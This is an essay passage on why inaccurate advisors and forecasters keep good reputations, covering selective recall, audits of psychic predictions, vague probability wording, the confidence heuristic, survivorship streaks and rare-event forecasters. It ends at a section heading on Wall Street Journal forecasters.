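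The bias depends only on the ratio of h to m. Someone who forgets 90% of both an advisor's hits and misses has little evidence to judge by, but their impression isn't biased. In the example the ratio is 2.7. In the experiment by Watt and colleagues it was 2.4, which would have the following effect on how accurate advisors of different quality seem.

| Actual accuracy | Remembered accuracy | Overrating, in points |
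|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 11 |
| 30% | 51% | 21 |
| 50% | 71% | 21 |
| 70% | 85% | 15 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

Mediocre advisors gain the most from selective recall, because the best have few misses to forget and the worst have so many that people still remember plenty of them. It also makes a very good advisor harder to tell from an average one, since the apparent gap between being right 90% of the time and 50% of the time shrinks from 40 points to 25.

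The table assumes that listeners judge an advisor by counting the hits and misses they remember. Many probably don't, and the careers of famous psychics suggest that one striking success can raise an advisor's reputation more than any such count.

### Jeane Dixon and the almanac psychics

In 1956 Dixon forecast that a Democrat would win the 1960 election and would then "be assassinated or die in office". *The Book of Predictions Fifteen Years Later* (Tuerkheimer and Vyse, 1997) dates the forecast to 1953 and points out that the second half followed a well-known pattern, in which every president elected at twenty-year intervals since 1840 had died in office. By 1960 Dixon had changed her mind and predicted that Richard Nixon would win. The Straight Dope notes that she said outright that Kennedy would fail to win the presidency. A full list of her predictions would include both forecasts, but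 she is famous for the earlier one.

Donnelly (1983), in *People's Almanac Predictions*, compared the advertised records of Dixon and other psychics with a complete count. In 1975 *The People's Almanac*, a bestselling American reference book, printed the "past records" of 15 psychics, which totaled 67 correct predictions, 45 wrong and 7 partly right, or 56% correct. The almanac also asked the psychics for new predictions, and Donnelly checked every one that had a date. Of these 72 predictions, 4 had come true by the end of 1981, 66 were wrong, and 2 were vague or partly right. Dixon got none of her four right. Criswell, who claimed to be right 86% of the time, got none of 18.

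Even the four hits weren't impressive. One was that Russia and the United States would remain leading powers, and another was that there would be no world war before 1980. The Berkeley Psychic Institute wrongly predicted that a nuclear war over fish would break out between Greenland and the Soviet Union in Labrador in May 1977.

The almanac's second volume, in 1978, showed the same pattern with a mostly new group. It credited ten psychics with being right more than two-thirds of the time. Donnelly could check 25 dated predictions by mid-1982, and one was right.

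The gap between 56% and 6% is too large for selective recall alone to explain. If the psychics had been as inaccurate before 1975 as they were afterward, whoever compiled the past records would have had to keep hits about 25 times as often as misses. The diary experiments found a ratio of two or three, which would make a 6% record feel like about 13%. The psychics or the editors probably chose which predictions to list, and Donnelly suspects that some of the "right" ones were vague statements that somebody reinterpreted later. One of the 1978 predictions could easily be reinterpreted this way. A psychic said that the health of Egypt's President Sadat would decline and leave him unable to perform his duties after 1980. Gunmen killed Sadat in October 1981. Donnelly scored the prediction as wrong, but someone who remembered only its gist might well call it a hit.

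A psychic can keep a good reputation despite a very poor record. Tuerkheimer and Vyse checked *The Book of Predictions*, a 1981 collection in which seven psychics made 93 predictions for the next fifteen years. Six were hits, and including partly correct predictions raised the total only to 13, or 14%. Bertie Catchings had 2 hits in 20 predictions, but in 1993 a Dallas newspaper called Catchings "the best in the business". Alan Vaughan had 1 hit in 12, but in 1994 a London paper reported that many people considered him the best predictor available.

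Seven experts in the same book, including a Nobel laureate in chemistry and the writer Isaac Asimov, did better but still poorly, with 8 hits in 51 predictions. The difference was statistically significant only when partial hits were counted along with clear ones. The experts made fewer predictions and mostly stayed within their own fields.

A single memorable hit is more likely to explain people's opinion of Catchings than a count of hits and misses, because the count would have had to leave out nearly all the misses. *The least likely of times* (2005), a set of three studies on how people predict their own feelings, supports this indirectly. People who were free to recall any instance of an event recalled instances as unusual as those recalled by people asked for an unusual one. But only those with a free choice went on to make extreme forecasts, apparently because they didn't realize that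 their example was unusual. The studies didn't deal with advisors, but someone who thinks of Dixon and recalls the Kennedy prediction may also not realize that it is an unusual example.

### The Australian count

The largest audit of psychics covers 3,811 predictions published in Australia between 2000 and 2020. Richard Saunders and a team of volunteers from Australian Skeptics, an organization that investigates paranormal claims, spent 12 years on it. They went through magazines page by page in state libraries and also searched YouTube, television and radio (Honeychurch, 2021, *The Great Australian Psychic Prediction Project*). They used archived copies of websites where they could, in case anyone had altered a prediction after the event.

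Australian Skeptics' *Psychic project full results released* lists 11% of the psychics' predictions as correct, 53% as wrong, 19% as too vague to judge, 2% as unknown and 15% as "expected", meaning that they stated the obvious. The success rate rises to 17% if only the clear hits and misses are counted, and to about 33% if the obvious predictions are also counted as correct. None of these figures would support a claim to see the future. HR Career's *Psychics strike less than guesses* reports that a control group of non-psychics did better by guessing, though that comparison is fair only if both groups faced equally hard questions.

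All the graders were skeptics. In *Richard Saunders, on testing nearly 4,000 psychic predictions*, Saunders told Eggo that most cases needed no judgment, because a candidate either won or lost. The team argued over the vague ones until it reached a consensus. He also suspected that a team of psychics would have found much better results, which is a fair reason to want graders who don't care about the answer.

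The audit didn't measure what viewers remembered, but it shows how much work it takes to find the misses. A viewer who wanted one psychic's full record would have had to do some of the same searching in libraries and web archives.

### When people do notice mistakes

There is also good evidence that people can remember failures well. Memory researchers have repeatedly found that people remember things that violate their expectations. *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory* (Yacoby, 2026) sets out several explanations. For instance, surprising things may attract more attention, or stand out more when people later search their memory. Greve, Cooper and colleagues found, within a single experimental design, better memory both for events that fit expectations and for events that violated them. So being wrong doesn't by itself make a prediction forgettable.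 When an advisor people trust gets something badly wrong in public, the mistake violates their expectations, and they may remember it for that reason.

A good reputation may also be easier for an advisor to lose than to gain. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) suggested this in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, after measuring how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People formed opinions of their advisors quickly and then revised them unevenly. This seems to be the opposite of selective recall, which should leave bad advisors with better reputations than they deserve.

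The two findings are compatible if people punish the errors they see and overlook the rest. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants must have had some way of telling good advice from bad, or they would have had no reason to revise their opinions. Someone who hears a pundit predict a war "sooner or later" may never learn whether the prediction was any good. People's sensitivity to the mistakes they see also affects their trust in algorithms, but it doesn't help them notice the mistakes they miss.

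To illustrate roughly how much this could matter, suppose each hit that listeners remember adds one point to an advisor's reputation and each miss they remember subtracts two. The recall rates are again invented.

| Advisor | Remembered hits | Remembered misses | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 right, listeners remember everything | 14 | 6 | +2.0 |
| 6 of 20 right, listeners recall 80% of hits and 30% of misses | 4.8 | 4.2 | −3.6 |
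| 6 of 20 right, listeners recall 80% of hits and 5% of misses | 4.8 | 0.7 | +3.4 |

With recall rates like those in the diary experiments, people would still rate the bad advisor below the good one, because remembering even a minority of the misses is enough to lower their opinion. They would rate the bad advisor higher only if they remembered almost none of the misses. So selective recall by itself probably isn't strong enough to protect advisors who make plain, dated predictions about things people follow, though it could protect advisors whose failures nobody notices.

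Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, a habit the researchers call egocentric discounting. So a listener who has forgotten all of a pundit's mistakes may still move only part of the way toward the pundit's view.

A deadline helps people notice a failed prediction only if they remember the deadline when it arrives. *The Book of Predictions* gave a year for every forecast, including one that doctors would be able to halt and cure virtually all cancers by about 1986, but a reader would have had to keep the book and go back to it. With an election forecast, the whole audience is watching when the results come in. Selective recall should therefore help people who warn of crashes and wars more than people who forecast elections or quarterly earnings.

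## How do vague wording and a confident manner protect an advisor from being wrong?

Even a listener who remembers everything an advisor said can't count the misses if the predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. The graders in the Australian audit of psychics classed 19% of the predictions as too vague to judge. Ordinary listeners rarely set a vague prediction aside. They decide what it meant, often after the event, when knowing what happened influences their interpretation.

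### How listeners complete a vague claim

DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes* (2022) gives an example from the philosopher David Johnson. A medium tells an audience about a name with an S sound, maybe a father figure. Someone answers that their husband Sam has just died and that his two sons miss him. The medium then says that Sam misses the boys too. The listener supplied the name, the marriage, the death and the sons, so anyone who later recalls that the medium "knew about Sam" is crediting the medium with the listener's information.

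Listeners fill in the details of a vague prediction from what happens later. If an advisor says "expect a setback at work", the listener can count a missed promotion, a canceled project or a quarrel with a colleague as the setback.

Suppose this prediction would come true for about 90% of people. It will then fit 90% of clients if the advisor has real insight, and also 90% if the advisor has none. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a listener's belief in the advisor should change:

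odds of insight afterward = odds of insight before × P(fits | insight) / P(fits | no insight)

An insightful advisor and a guesser would each be right about this prediction 90% of the time. The fraction is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the listener should believe in the advisor as much as before when it comes true. "You will lose your job by the end of March" is a better test of insight. If an insightful advisor would be right about that 30% of the time and a guesser 3% of the time, the fraction is 10. A listener who gave the advisor a 10% chance of having insight should raise that to 53% if the prediction comes true. The specific prediction fails more often, even when a good advisor makes it, but its success is evidence of insight.

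Listeners make a mistake when they count the setback as a hit without asking how often a guesser would have been right. Someone who assumes that a guesser is right about such things half the time will use a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 instead of 1. After five such predictions come true, their confidence that the advisor has insight will have risen from 10% to 68%, when it should have stayed at 10%.

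### Forer's identical personality sketches

A night-club graphologist once told the psychologist Bertram Forer that reading character from handwriting must be scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded, and he later showed something similar in class. *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes the experiment. Thirty-nine psychology students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

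The students rated how well the sketch revealed their personality, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). All but five gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was 4.3. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985), a review of later research on the effect, gives the same figure. Students accepted about 10 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. Thirty-eight of the 39 students agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

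Forer also asked the students to rate the questionnaire itself, and 38 gave it a 4 or a 5. The rating was not significantly related to how many statements a student had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. So a certain number of statements that fitted were enough for students to approve of the method, and the ones that didn't fit did little to lower their opinion of it. An advisor who mixes safe generalities with a few wrong guesses could benefit in the same way.

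The experiment had no comparison group that received specific or genuine sketches, so the average rating of 4.3 doesn't show how much of the approval came from vagueness and how much from flattery or the teacher's authority. The statements also described the present, whereas a forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. The high ratings are still a solid finding, and repetitions in the 1970s and 1980s averaged about 4.2.

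Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students present to recall their ratings. By then they knew about the trick. Eight remembered giving the sketch a lower rating than they had, and none remembered giving a higher one. People who discover they were fooled by a vague statement may therefore forget how impressed they were, and see less reason to be careful next time.

Forer advised testing whether a description distinguishes a client from other people, instead of asking the client whether it fits. One way is to ask a judge to match several descriptions to several people. A sketch that is the same for everyone must fail this test, however much people like it. Forer reports that trained clinicians' inferences had done fairly well in such matching tests, but the graphologists' had not.

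### What "serious possibility" meant

Experts who want to be understood can also produce vague forecasts. In March 1951 a US National Intelligence Estimate concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that approved the wording. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

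No attack came, so a member who meant 20% would have received a Brier penalty of 0.04, Kent 0.42, and a member who meant 80% 0.64. If the Soviet bloc had attacked, the penalties for the 20% and 80% members would have been reversed. The published sentence can't be scored, and whatever happened, someone on the board could have honestly said it was roughly what they had expected.

Kent and a colleague responded by tying five phrases to numerical ranges.

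| Phrase | Range of probabilities |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

By his own account, Kent wanted analysts to keep using words but choose them from the chart. *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018) quotes a popular retelling by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin in which he instead recognizes that the solution was to use numbers. Even the chart was too much for many analysts. Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" said he was giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up the idea of an agreed vocabulary. The analysts who liked definitions also disagreed with each other. Photo interpreters, for example, had defined "possible" to mean roughly what Kent meant by "probable".

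A CIA survey from the same period, which Wark reports in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but much disagreement about other expressions. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that two people often have very different numbers in mind for the same phrase, and that readers often ignore guidelines for translating words into numbers.

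Printing the number next to the phrase, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)", helps readers understand it. In earlier experiments, including one with samples from 24 countries, readers agreed more closely about what a phrase meant when the number was beside it than when they had only a separate table. Wintle and colleagues compared four formats with 924 people, using the US intelligence community's scale, and the combined format again did better.

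Kent wrote that when analysts face a difficult estimate, they look, consciously or not, for an expression that seems definite but relieves them of responsibility, such as "serious possibility."

### Why "could happen" is never wrong

Kent noted that it is possible for any of the ten horses in a race to win, however poor its chances. "It could happen" claims only that the probability is above zero. That claim is true if the event happens, and it may still have been true if the event doesn't, because many things that could have happened did not.

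A single miss doesn't prove a 70% forecast wrong, but a run of them can show that the advisor is overconfident. If an advisor gives 70% to a hundred separate events and only 40 happen, the advisor was almost certainly overconfident. But an advisor who warns that a hundred things "could" happen hasn't said anything false, even if none of them does. "May" and "might" protect an advisor in the same way, and so does leaving out a deadline.

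A phrase like "serious possibility" gives a reader some idea of the odds, so it is more useful than "could", but the reader can still reinterpret it after learning the outcome. In the extreme case, the reader takes it to mean 80% whenever the event happens and 20% whenever it doesn't. The advisor's remembered Brier score (lower is better) is then 0.04, no matter which events happen. An advisor who actually meant 50% each time would have scored 0.25.

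Real readers probably don't stretch words that far, and words don't always protect the forecaster. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) compared forecasters who used words with forecasters who used numbers. Among those who gave an event a low probability, the ones who used numbers kept more credibility if it happened, and the ones who used words kept more if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference.

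Their second experiment suggests a reason. Verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, and numbers did the reverse. "It's unlikely" sounds like advice not to worry, which looks bad if the event happens, while "a 20% chance" leaves open that it might happen. If this is right, words that don't favor either outcome, such as "possible", protect an advisor best.

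### Confidence when nobody can see the record

Vague wording keeps listeners from catching an advisor's mistakes, but confidence can give them more reason to believe the advisor in the first place. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students evaluate two fictional financial advisors who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Both predicted the same direction for each stock and were right 18 times out of 24, but the overconfident advisor added 15 points, saying 80% where the other said 65%.

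In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor. In the third, an advisor's confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought the advisor had made, although both advisors had made the same calls. Price and Stone call this the *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. The third experiment comes close to demonstrating overrating directly, because the experimenters knew the advisors' record and asked students what they believed about it. But a difference in how students rated the two advisors could also mean that they underrated the cautious one.

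The overconfidence was also hard to spot. If the cautious advisor had always said 75% and the other had always said 90%, their Brier scores would have differed only slightly, at 0.19 and 0.21.

Experiments with courtroom witnesses seem to contradict this result. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damaged witnesses' credibility more when they had been confident about it. In one case described in The Psychologist, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. In a follow-up, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they get evidence about how well the two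 match. People seem to learn to use such evidence as they grow up. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, but children of five and six did not.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tried to explain why the results conflicted. Their participants guessed people's weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, then revised their guesses after hearing from an advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body. Accurate guesses earned participants tickets for a $100 prize draw. The confident advisors claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and the unconfident ones about 30%. Some advisors were right about five photographs in a row, and others were wrong about all five.

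When 184 participants learned the true weight after each guess, they rated inaccurate advisors as less credible if the advisors had been confident (2.23 on a five-point scale) than if they had been unconfident (2.84). Confidence still helped accurate advisors, who scored 4.00 with it and 3.67 without it. A second study, with 377 participants, varied access to feedback on the advisor's accuracy. Some participants got it free, some could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to see it, and some couldn't get it at all. The table shows how far participants moved from their own guess toward the advisor's, as a fraction of the distance between the two, where 1 means adopting the advice completely.

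| Feedback on accuracy | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Without feedback, participants followed inaccurate advisors as closely as accurate ones, because they could judge advisors only by their confidence.

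When participants had no feedback, they rated the credibility of confident advisors at 3.54, well below the 4.41 that people gave confident advisors they knew to be accurate. But people moved about as far toward the advice in both cases. A survey asking people how much they trust an advisor could therefore miss much of the advisor's influence.

Confidence also discouraged people from checking. When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of those with an unconfident advisor bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confident advisors were about twice as persuasive as unconfident ones among people who never bought feedback, but confidence made no difference among those who did. People chose whether to buy feedback, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

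Price and Stone's students did get feedback on each stock, so a lack of feedback can't be the whole explanation. Sah and colleagues point out that the students had no money at stake and made no predictions of their own, so they may not have attended closely to the feedback. The overconfidence was also much harder to see. An advisor who is 95% sure five times and wrong every time is plainly overconfident, but if two advisors get the same predictions right, the one who says 80% doesn't look worse than the one who says 65% to someone who only counts correct predictions. So people do punish overconfidence when they can see it easily, but a moderate amount may help an advisor even when the outcomes are public.

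Vague predictions leave listeners permanently in the no-feedback condition, unable to learn whether the advisor was right. Sah and colleagues similarly note that predictions by political candidates and management consultants are often too vague, too conditional or too distant to assess. When an advisor makes such predictions confidently, listeners have a reason to believe the advisor and no good opportunity to change their minds. By contrast, they can soon check an equally confident weather forecast against the actual weather.

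### A confident manner makes no claim

Advisors can also express confidence through posture and voice. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) tested whether people punish this nonverbal confidence as they punish confident statements. In the first experiment, 444 people chose one of two men as a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from photographs of faces. Half read the men's statements about a practice round. One man was confident he had done better than the vast majority, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. The other half saw videos of the men talking only about their backgrounds. One sat expansively and spoke in a confident voice, while the other hunched, looked down and spoke softly.

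Participants chose a partner, learned that both men had scored below average in the practice round, and chose again.

| How the men showed confidence | Chose the confident man before | Chose the confident man after |
|---|---|---|
| In words | 68% | 40% |
| Through manner | 69% | 67% |

The result was nearly the same when the potential partners were women and when students met the men in person, although the scores in the in-person version were average.

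Participants still counted the bad score against the man with the confident manner. Their rating of how much they wanted him as a partner fell from 4.12 to 2.82 on a six-point scale, a bigger drop than the hunched man's. He stayed ahead because he had started much higher and nobody could blame him for breaking a promise.

Tenney and colleagues call this plausible deniability. In another experiment, both men got poor scores and then said they had never been confident about the task. Participants found this claim much more believable from the man who had only acted confident (3.63 out of 6) than from the one who had said he was (2.33). The researchers then showed people the same silent behavior, but some believed the men were doing the emotion task and others believed they were rating products online. A confident manner hurt a man's standing only when people could connect it to the task he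 later did badly.

A confident manner therefore protects an advisor much as vague wording does, because neither commits the advisor to a definite claim that the outcome could contradict. However, these people were choosing a partner for a game after knowing each other for one minute. A client who has followed a consultant's advice for years has had more chances to notice what the consultant was confident about.

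### Audiences don't demand certainty

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that people will mostly listen to advisors who admit uncertainty, although advisors sometimes excuse overconfidence by saying the public won't. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but they didn't dislike advisors who gave a range, stated a numerical probability, or said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisors, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. One exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants didn't like it when confident-seeming advisors qualified their advice with "probably".

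*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people followed advice when money depended on it, whereas the studies above measured what people thought of advisors and their advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 people predicted things such as the total points in a football game, then saw a forecast from a statistical model or, in two of the studies, a human advisor. For example, some saw only a best guess of 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

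The effect of giving a range didn't depend on the quality of the advice or on whether people had information about the advisor's past performance, so a range may make people rely more on poor advice as well as good advice. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people find an advisor who admits uncertainty more credible and that they also use the range to check their own guess. For example, someone who predicted 70 points can see that their guess falls outside the model's range.

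This is compatible with Price and Stone's results, even though their students preferred the more extreme probabilities. Both of their advisors admitted some uncertainty, and the more extreme one seemed better at telling good stocks from bad. People may want an advisor to be informative without claiming to know everything, which would explain why they dislike "I'm not sure" but accept "70%". People also differ in how they judge confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025) found in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is highly certain.

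Audiences reward a confident tone, so they are probably responsible for some of it, but advisors can't fairly blame them for false certainty.

### When vagueness is honest

Some knowledge is imprecise, and an exact number can misrepresent it. An advisor may have no basis for choosing 35% over 45% as the chance that a government will fall within ten years. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* found that people tended to use words for uncertainty about their own knowledge and numbers for how often things happen. The difference shrank greatly when the researchers made the two kinds of uncertainty equally precise, which suggests that people choose words partly because what they know is vague.

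Kent took this problem seriously, despite his irritation with the poets. He dropped his first chart, which had 11 phrases, because it drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. He also kept the bare word "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate, so that readers would prepare for them anyway. This would work only if analysts used the word sparingly, because readers who see too many trivial possibilities stop paying attention.

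Clients can push advisors toward false precision. Kent describes officials who insisted on figures for Chinese missiles years in advance, and who threatened to ask someone less expert if the analysts refused. His office once had to compile tables showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts feared that the tables would get separated from the warnings in the text, so they printed a caution across them in red.

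This is a good argument against stating 37% when the evidence supports only a range of 20% to 50%, but it doesn't justify saying "could", because a range also allows for imprecision and can still turn out to be wrong. If an advisor gives that range for a hundred separate events and 80 happen, the advisor was mistaken. The advisor also has to choose the range before the outcome, whereas a grader who later puts a number on "a real risk" has to guess what the advisor meant, as the State Department did with "serious possibility".

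## Why do the advisors we hear about look better than the rest?

Even when predictions are precise, listeners get a false impression if they hear only from the advisors who were right, an effect called *survivorship*. Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin flips. About half get the first flip right, and a quarter get the first two right. On average, N guessers produce N × (1/2)ᵏ perfect records over k flips, so here one person gets all ten right. Another ten people, on average, get nine right. If the public hears only about the person with the perfect record, that person will look skilled despite having only guessed.

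The record is less impressive if the listener picked the guesser after seeing the results. A listener who picks one guesser before the first flip has a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing ten correct guesses, while one who waits until the end and asks who did best has a 63% chance of finding a perfect record.

A perfect record is some evidence of skill if some people in the group are skilled. Suppose 10 of the 1,024 can call the flips correctly 70% of the time. Each of them has a 2.8% chance of getting ten in a row right, so together they produce 0.28 perfect records on average, while the guessers produce 0.99. The chance that someone with a perfect record is skilled is then about 22%. That is far higher than the 1% chance for someone picked at random, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

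### Opposite predictions to different people

An old mail fraud is designed to produce such streaks. The fraudster writes to 1,024 people about a share, telling half that it will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week, the fraudster writes only to the 512 who got the correct prediction and splits them the same way. After five rounds, 32 people have received five correct predictions in a row, and the fraudster offers to sell them the next prediction.

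A good memory would not have protected the 32 recipients. Even if each had kept every letter, their complete and accurate records would contain no wrong predictions, because those all went to other people.

*When Transparency Fails* (Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang, 2024) describes a "forex guru" on Instagram who sent opposite currency predictions to different groups of followers, then publicized only the correct ones. Thousands of people, mostly young adults, put significant sums into his trading signals, and many lost heavily. Even without fraud, any advisor, including a chatbot, that gives different predictions to enough people will give some of them a run of correct ones by luck.

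### Paying for predictions of a coin

*Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* (Powdthavee and Riyanto, 2014) tested whether people fall for such a streak when they know that nobody can predict the outcome. In the experiment, 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin flips. To avoid suspicion of a loaded coin, the students supplied the coins, student volunteers flipped them, and both the coin and the flipper changed during the game.

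Each student also had five sealed envelopes, one per round, each containing a prediction of that round's flip. A student could pay 10 tokens to open the envelope before betting. Students who didn't pay opened it for free after the flip, so everyone learned whether the prediction had been right. The researchers had split the predictions as in the mail fraud, a method they had seen the magician Derren Brown use for horse races on British television. After four rounds, 23 students had seen only correct predictions.

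The researchers set aside the 55 students who bought the first prediction, before they had any evidence about the envelopes, and looked at the other 323. About 9% of those whose first prediction was correct bought the second, and 43% of those who had seen four correct predictions bought the fifth. Only 1% to 4% bought after a mixture of right and wrong predictions. With other differences between students held constant, a perfect streak raised the chance of buying by 5.5 percentage points in round two, 15 in round three, 21 in round four and 27 in round five.

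Between 72% and 89% of buyers, depending on the round, also followed the prediction in their envelope when they bet. In the last three rounds, buyers' bets were roughly 27% to 51% larger than other students' bets, though the difference in round four wasn't statistically significant. This is *reliance* on an advisor, even though everyone could have worked out in advance that its true accuracy was 50%.

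The students also took a probability test that paid for correct answers, and a streak affected high scorers about as much as low scorers. High scorers tended to buy somewhat less overall, but the difference wasn't significant in the earlier rounds. Chicago Booth Review describes a similar finding by Roberts, Hastie and Todorov about people's own lucky results. Those who knew more about odds were more pessimistic, but their past performance influenced them just as much.

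The 43% is uncertain because it represents about ten people at most. They also may not have been foolish, since a student might have wondered why the researchers had put out the envelopes at all. Suppose a student starts with a 1% suspicion that a hidden trick makes the predictions always correct. Four correct predictions in a row are 16 times as likely with the trick as without it, so the suspicion should rise to 14%, which makes the fifth prediction 57% likely to be correct. Paying 10 tokens for it is then worthwhile for anyone who plans to bet more than about 72, and the students in Singapore started with 300.

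When Powdthavee and Riyanto asked the Singapore students for their reasons, those who bought after four correct predictions mostly cited the predictions' past accuracy and didn't mention trickery. This is only weak evidence that they didn't suspect a trick, since someone who sensed that *something* was behind the streak might give the same answer. The experiment shows that a short streak makes people rely on useless predictions, but it is less clear what those people believed at the time.

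### Telling people how the streak arose

In the 2024 follow-up, Powdthavee and colleagues tested whether explaining the trick would help. They ran the game again with 750 students in Singapore and showed about half of them a diagram of how the predictions had been split. They also varied where the 10 points went. Some students paid the experimenters for a prediction, while others got one by donating the money to the charity CARE International.

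The table shows the share of students who paid or donated for the next prediction after a perfect streak. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and the number of students with each streak.

| Group | After three correct | After four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, no explanation | 27% (6 of 22) | 36% (4 of 11) |
| Paid, with explanation | 12% (3 of 25) | 17% (2 of 12) |
| Donated, no explanation | 68% (13 of 19) | 90% (9 of 10) |
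| Donated, with explanation | 32% (6 of 19) | 45% (5 of 11) |

The researchers conclude that explaining the process reduces demand for useless predictions, but that the effect weakens when people donate instead of paying. The first claim is plausible but not firmly established. Among students who had no explanation, three correct predictions raised buying by an estimated 18 points. Among those who had one, the paper's text reports an effect of almost exactly zero, but the figures it adds together come to about 6 points, which matches the paper's results table. The difference between the two paying groups isn't statistically significant. After two correct predictions, the explanation made no visible difference.

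The explanation cut demand by roughly half among both payers and donors, with a larger drop in percentage points among donors. Demand without the explanation was higher among donors, so nearly half the students with four correct predictions still donated after hearing the explanation.

Some of that was presumably generosity, since a gift to CARE does good whether or not the prediction is useful. But students gave much more readily after a streak of correct predictions than after mixed results, and those who bought or donated tended to follow the prediction and place larger bets. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that donors were trying to keep their luck going by doing a good deed, but concede that a winning streak may just have put people in a generous mood.

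### Why a rare hit can be a bad sign

In the coin game every guesser is equally good, so the one with the perfect record is no worse than the others. But *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that forecasters who successfully predict rare events can be worse than average. The paper combines a formal model with two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasters.

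In the model, extreme events are rare, so even a striking clue is usually a false alarm. A forecaster who accounts for this seldom predicts an extreme event. A forecaster who overreacts to clues predicts extreme events often, and so is more likely to have predicted the one that happens.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 20 of 1,000 quarters end in a crash. A warning sign appears before 16 of the crashes, but also in 98 of the 980 quarters without one. When the sign appears, the chance of a crash is 16 in 114, or 14%. Each time it appears, a careful forecaster who has to answer yes or no says no, while an overreactor predicts a crash.

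| | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes predicted correctly | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 98 |
| Quarters called wrongly | 20 (2%) | 102 (10.2%) |

Everyone who correctly predicted a crash is an overreactor, so someone who looks for "the person who saw it coming" will find only overreactors. They are wrong five times as often as the careful forecasters.

Forecasts of inflation or interest rates are numbers and not yes-or-no calls, but they work in the same way. A sensible forecaster moves only part of the way from the usual value toward what a clue suggests:

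forecast = usual value + w × (clue − usual value), where w = variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of the clue's errors)

Suppose outcomes and the clue's errors both follow bell curves and vary by the same amount. The sensible forecaster's w is then one half, while an overreactor takes the clue at face value and uses a w of 1. If an extreme outcome is one more than two standard deviations above the usual value, the overreactor forecasts about 64% of the extreme outcomes as extreme, and the sensible forecaster about 6%. But the overreactor's average squared error is twice as large.

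The argument requires that some forecasters overreact, and there is evidence that they do. Broer and Kohlhas found in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that professional forecasters revise their economic forecasts too much overall, though they underreact to some public information. The model doesn't require overreaction to be universal, because it depends on forecasters differing from one another.

### The *Wall Street Journal* forecasters

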